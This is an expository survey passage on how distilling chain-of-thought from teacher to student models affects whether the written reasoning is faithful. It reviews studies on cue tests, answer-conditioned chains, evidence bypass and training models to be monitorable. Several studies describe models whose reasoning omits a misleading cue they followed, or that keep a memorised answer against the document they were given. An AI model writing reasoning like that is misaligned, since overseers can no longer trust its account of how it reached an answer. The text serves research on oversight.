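Wang lists the faithfulness of written reasoning among the things a student model can lose. Many recent students learn mainly from a teacher's chains of thought, the steps it writes before giving an answer, and they learn to write such steps themselves. The student's text then looks like an account of how it reached its answer.

### Copying traces and scoring the student's own

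In the usual recipe, the teacher writes a chain $r$ and an answer $\hat y$ for each question $x$, and researchers keep only the chains that end in the right answer. The student, whose probabilities are $P_S$, then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{copy}} = -\sum_{(x,\,r,\,\hat y)} \log P_S(r, \hat y \mid x)$$

According to *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026), this form of distillation dominates because it needs only the teacher's text. Companies often keep their models' token probabilities private, and different model families split text into different tokens.

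A student trained this way practises only on the teacher's sentences, but in use it has to continue its own. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores it. At each token $t$, the loss compares the student's probabilities $p_t$ for the next token with the teacher's probabilities $q_t$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OPD}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P_S}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t}\sum_v p_t(v)\log\frac{p_t(v)}{q_t(v)}\right]$$

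If the student gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the teacher gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the inner sum is about 1.76. If their probabilities match, the sum is 0. Neither loss rewards the student for describing its own computation accurately.

Some of what a student model writes after distillation comes from habits it already had. In *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) had distilled models solve new problems, then computed the probability that the teacher, the distilled model and the original student each gave to every sentence in the solutions. If the teacher gives a sentence a probability of 0.6 and the original student gives it 0.1, the sentence probably comes from the teacher. If the teacher and original student roughly agree but the distilled model gives the sentence a much higher probability, distillation has strengthened a habit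 the student already had. These two kinds of sentence made up more than 70 percent of the text on average. Sentences from the teacher were most common near the start of a solution, where the models analyse the question and plan. In two of the distilled models, sentences from strengthened habits were more common in wrong solutions than in right ones.

### Relying on the text without describing the computation

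According to *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a written reasoning step is faithful when the model's activations encode its content and this encoding affects the output.

Both conditions are hard to test. Li and colleagues had a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model look for security flaws in code. Simple classifiers could tell from the model's activations, as it reread its own reasoning, whether the text contained a given step, such as identifying a vulnerability. But classifiers that saw only the text did about as well, so the activations may just have reflected what the model was reading. Removing the direction associated with identifying a vulnerability changed 15 of 59 verdicts, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions. This is some, but not very strong, evidence that the encoded content matters.

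Most studies test written reasoning from outside the model. In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (August 2025) asked models for an answer before any reasoning and again after each step. The questions were multiple-choice and covered common sense, law-school admission tests and graduate science. Distilled reasoning models' final answers differed from their first in 65 percent of cases. The figure was 25 percent for instruction-tuned models, which learn to follow requests, and 24 percent for full reasoning models, which learn to write long chains of reasoning through reinforcement learning.

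The distilled models' first and final answers differed 65 percent of the time, partly because the first answers were poor. A first answer picked at random from four options would differ from the final one 75 percent of the time, and the distilled models started out much less certain than the others. They still needed the chain of thought to do well. Their probability for the final answer usually rose during the chain, often with a sharp jump near the end, whereas in instruction-tuned models it mostly stayed flat.

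A second test showed that a model can rely on a chain of reasoning that is unfaithful. The researchers added a misleading cue to the question, either a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option or a metadata field containing an answer. They counted a chain as unfaithful if the model switched to the suggested option without acknowledging that it had used the cue. In two of the smaller distilled models, unfaithful chains often still guided the model towards the suggested option.

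Suppose a professor's remark leads a model to write arguments only for option C, and these arguments raise its probability for C from 0.3 to 0.9. The text strongly influences the answer, and deleting it might well change the answer, but a reader would not learn from it why the model wrote no arguments for B. Conversely, full reasoning models sometimes acknowledged the cue in text that had little influence on the answer, because they had been confident in the suggested answer from the start.

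The cue test can detect a model's omission of a factor only if researchers planted that factor. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) describes training models to mention such factors. A copy of the model receives private instructions to explain how it used or rejected a hint, and the student model learns to write the same text without those instructions. Another model screens out reasoning chains that are unclear about the hint or contradict their own answer. This could make hints easier to spot in the text, but a clear, consistent statement about a hint can still be false.

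### Attention to the same steps

In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026) looked inside the models for signs that students inherit how a teacher reasons. They used attention heads that repeatedly attend to a few earlier sentences in a reasoning chain, and scored each sentence by the attention it received through these heads from sentences at least several steps later. The teacher was a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and the student was Llama-3.2-3B. Both read the same 128 chains written by the teacher, and the researchers compared the two models' rankings of the sentences before and after distillation.

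| Measure of agreement | Before distillation | After distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation, mathematics (MATH) | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Rank correlation, general knowledge (MMLU) | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Overlap of top five sentences, MATH | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Overlap of top five sentences, MMLU | 0.23 | 0.31 |

The overlap is again the number of shared items divided by the number of distinct items. On MATH, the rise from 0.33 to 0.41 means the lists shared roughly 2.9 sentences instead of 2.5.

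Hartman and colleagues conclude that the student inherits the teacher's important steps. Agreement between the two models increases on every measure, but most of it was there before the student had seen any of the teacher's chains. That earlier agreement must come from the text itself or from habits that language models share. The experiment also lacks a student trained on another teacher's chains, so the increase could come from practice with long mathematical reasoning rather than from anything particular to this teacher. Attention weights are also limited evidence in general, because two models can attend to the same sentence and do different things with it.

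Evidence from the models' outputs suggests the opposite. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) compares the reasoning patterns of people, the teacher DeepSeek-R1 and its students. The teacher's pattern correlated with people's at 0.52, but the students' patterns resembled neither, and distillation made them less like the teacher's than before. The two results are compatible because one concerns which parts of the teacher's text models attend to as they read it, and the other concerns how students reason by themselves. Given both results, we can't safely assume that a student that sounds like its teacher also reasons like it.

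### Chains written towards a known answer

When a teacher model fails to solve a training problem, a common fix is to show it the answer and ask for a chain of reasoning that leads there. The chain passes the usual filter because its answer is correct, but it looks like a derivation even though the teacher wrote it to justify an answer it had been given.

In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (July 2026), Lee, Lee and colleagues measured how a student model is affected by training on chains of thought written with the answer in view. Qwen3-8B wrote two correct chains for each of 935 mathematics problems, one without seeing the answer and one after being given the answer and asked to reach it. The researchers trained one copy of the same model on each set. On the MATH-500 test, the copy trained on chains written without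 the answer scored 95.1 percent, about the same as before training, while the other scored 78.9 percent. On harder competition problems, they scored 71.7 and 44.4 percent respectively.

Showing the teacher the answer lowered the student's score only a little, and most of the drop came from asking the teacher to argue towards that answer. When the prompt showed the answer but told the teacher to derive it first, the student scored 90.7. With two more neutral instructions, it scored 93.7 and 94.3.

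Chains written with the answer tend to state it early. The answer appeared in the first fifth of the text in 47.4 percent of these chains, compared with 26.6 percent of those written blind. The students showed a similar difference, although neither was given answers during the test. On problems that both students and the untrained model solved, the student trained on answer-conditioned chains stated its answer early 45.2 percent of the time, compared with 35.8 percent for the other student. The researchers then deleted the line where the answer first appeared from the 438 chains that stated it early. This recovered 24.6 of the 29.8 points that a student lost by training on those chains.

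An early answer suggests that the reasoning after it is a justification, but doesn't prove it, because a model can also solve an easy problem quickly and then check its answer. But the experiment shows that filtering for correct answers can't separate reasoning that derives an answer from reasoning that justifies one already chosen, and that a student model can learn the difference anyway.

Lee and colleagues found no loss of accuracy on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and science, where a model can pick the right option without a sound derivation. The written reasoning can still get worse on such tests. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) distilled Qwen3-8B from a DeepSeek teacher on medical exam questions. Accuracy by majority vote over 64 attempts rose from 74.7 to 84.1 percent, but the share of reasoning steps that another language model judged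 factually wrong also rose, from 30.6 to 50.3 percent. Two clinical experts labelled 450 steps without knowing which model had written them, and each found an increase in factual errors of about 13 percentage points.

In one case, the student chose the right option both before and after distillation, but only the distilled version confused a kidney's inability to dilute urine with an inability to concentrate it. Keeping only chains with correct answers wouldn't solve the problem, because even on questions that both versions answered correctly, the error rate in the reasoning rose from 22.1 percent before distillation to 37.5 percent after it.

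The teacher had seen the answer for 4.3 percent of the training chains. Retraining without those chains removed about a quarter of the increase in errors, so most of the increase had another cause. The student's average confidence before any reasoning fell from 0.75 to 0.64, and it settled on its answer later in the chain, so it had not simply started to pick an answer first and justify it afterward. A false step can be faithful if the model relied on the false belief, so the error rates don't measure faithfulness. Together, the results show that a student can depend more on its reasoning while that reasoning becomes less reliable for readers.

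### Keeping the answer after the evidence changes

When a model answers questions about a document, researchers can test its use of evidence by changing the document. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (November 2026) did this in *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control* with QASPER, a set of questions about scientific papers on language processing. They edited the one fact that determined the answer, for example changing an improvement of 4.2 points to 2.4, and updated every passage that depended on it. They left the question and the rest of the paper the same. Reviewers checked that each edited test document supported only the new answer.

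The student was Qwen3-4B, and the teacher was a 30-billion-parameter model from the same family. The researchers call it evidence bypass when a model answers correctly from the original document and then gives the same answer after the edit. The table shows results in percent, and the bypass column covers only questions that the row's model answered correctly from the original.

| Training | Accuracy, original document | Accuracy, edited document | Bypass | Claims the document supports |
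|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 44.5 | 20.1 | 69.8 |
| Correct answers only | 50.2 | 43.8 | 23.7 | 67.5 |
| Copied chains | 51.4 | 42.3 | 29.6 | 64.2 |
| On-policy distillation | 52.4 | 39.2 | 35.8 | 57.0 |
| On-policy, paired documents | 51.9 | 42.7 | 25.9 | 65.4 |

Among the first four rows, each gain in accuracy on the original documents comes with worse results on every other measure. On-policy distillation raised accuracy from 49.0 to 52.4 percent, while bypass rose from 20.1 to 35.8 percent. The bypass rates aren't strictly comparable because each model answers a different set of questions correctly, but as a share of all questions, bypass still rose from about 10 to about 19 percent.

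The distilled student kept nearly all its gain when the researchers paraphrased the decisive passage, so it had not become sensitive to edits in general. When they deleted the passage, the student should have replied that the document didn't contain enough information. It did so in 14.4 percent of cases, down from 22.0 percent before distillation.

Bypass seems to depend heavily on the student's prior preferences. Xu and colleagues measured how strongly the student favoured the original answer before distillation and without any document. Distillation raised bypass from 12 to 17 percent in the quarter of questions with the weakest preference, and from 29 to 49 percent in the quarter with the strongest.

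Bypass doesn't prove that the written reasoning is unfaithful. A student model could override the edited figure with a memorized one and report this in its reasoning. The reasoning would then be faithful, although the response would be wrong because the prompt told the models to use only the document. But the share of claims in the text that the document supported also fell, from 69.8 to 57.0 percent, even as the student answered more questions correctly.

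### Pairing documents to repair the loss

If each question in ordinary training data comes with only one document, the data can't teach a student to depend on that document. A student that ignores the document and answers from the question alone could have the same loss as any student that reads it and gets the training questions right.

Pairing each question with two documents that support different answers separates a student that uses the documents from one that ignores them. A student that ignores them must give each answer the same probability whichever document it sees. The two probabilities add up to at most 1, so its average loss is at least $\log 2$, or about 0.69, which it reaches when each is 0.5. If it always picks the same answer to a question, it is right at most half the time.

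Xu and colleagues therefore applied on-policy distillation to both documents and added a penalty:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} = \sum_{b\in\{0,1\}}\max\Big(0,\ m - s(a^b\mid x^b) + s(a^{1-b}\mid x^b)\Big)$$

Here $x^b$ is the question with document $b$, $a^b$ is the answer that document supports, and $s$ is the student's average log-probability per answer token. The margin $m$ was 0.2. If the supported answer scores −0.5 and the other −0.6, the gap is 0.1, so the penalty for that document is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1.

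In the last row of the table, the student kept 85 percent of its gain on original documents and recovered 66 percent of the accuracy it had lost on edited ones. On a second dataset and with a smaller student, the recovery was between 54 and 62 percent. The repair is only partial, because the student still did worse on edited documents than it had before any distillation and kept the old answer more often.

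The penalty was necessary. Training on both documents without it lowered bypass to 27.2 percent, but accuracy on edited documents was 38.5 percent, slightly below that of ordinary on-policy distillation. The student dropped the old answer more often but did not get better at finding the new one.

Another change worked better but requires someone to mark the passage containing the answer in every training document. When the researchers showed the marked passage to the teacher but not the student, the student's accuracy rose to 60.6 percent on original documents and 52.6 percent on edited ones, and bypass fell to 14.8 percent. So on-policy distillation doesn't have to weaken the use of evidence. The tests of the paired method used new documents but the same kinds of edits as the training, so they don't show whether the student would also notice evidence that changes in other ways.

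### Ratings of students' explanations

People who read a student's explanation see only one version of it and can't run such tests. In *Honey, I Shrunk the Language Model*, Hendriks, Spitzer and colleagues (2025) asked 117 people in February 2024 to rate explanations from four small students, all versions of the older T5 model. Each person rated 12 explanations of answers to common-sense questions for plausibility, understandability, completeness, satisfaction and contrastiveness (whether they explain why the model chose one answer over the others).

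None of these ratings tests faithfulness. Completeness comes closest, since the researchers define it partly as describing the reasoning process in suitable detail. But the raters saw a question, an answer and an explanation, and could not compare the explanation with the process. They also saw only explanations of correct answers, so they couldn't tell whether a student would explain a mistake just as convincingly.

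The student's training is another reason not to treat the ratings as a measure of faithfulness. The teacher, Llama-2-13B, wrote its explanations after seeing the correct answer. Through multitask training, the student then learned to produce an answer when the prompt contained one label and an explanation when it contained another. It could therefore answer without writing the explanation, and the loss did not require the two to have the same basis.

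The best-rated student learned from explanations that the teacher had criticised and rewritten. It scored 0.28 above the lowest-rated student on the five-point scale, mainly because raters found its explanations more complete and more contrastive, meaning better at explaining why it chose one answer over the others. Plausibility ratings didn't differ significantly among the four students. In the larger of the two model sizes, training on the rewritten explanations lowered accuracy by 2.2 points compared with the same training on the originals, and the study has no evidence that the rewriting made the explanations more faithful.

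The lowest-rated student model was trained only with counterfactual training. It learned to answer ordinary questions and, when the prompt supplied a wrong explanation, to give the wrong answer that matched it. This at least rewards answers that depend on an explanation, though not one the student wrote. Raters who saw only finished explanations couldn't have told whether the training worked.
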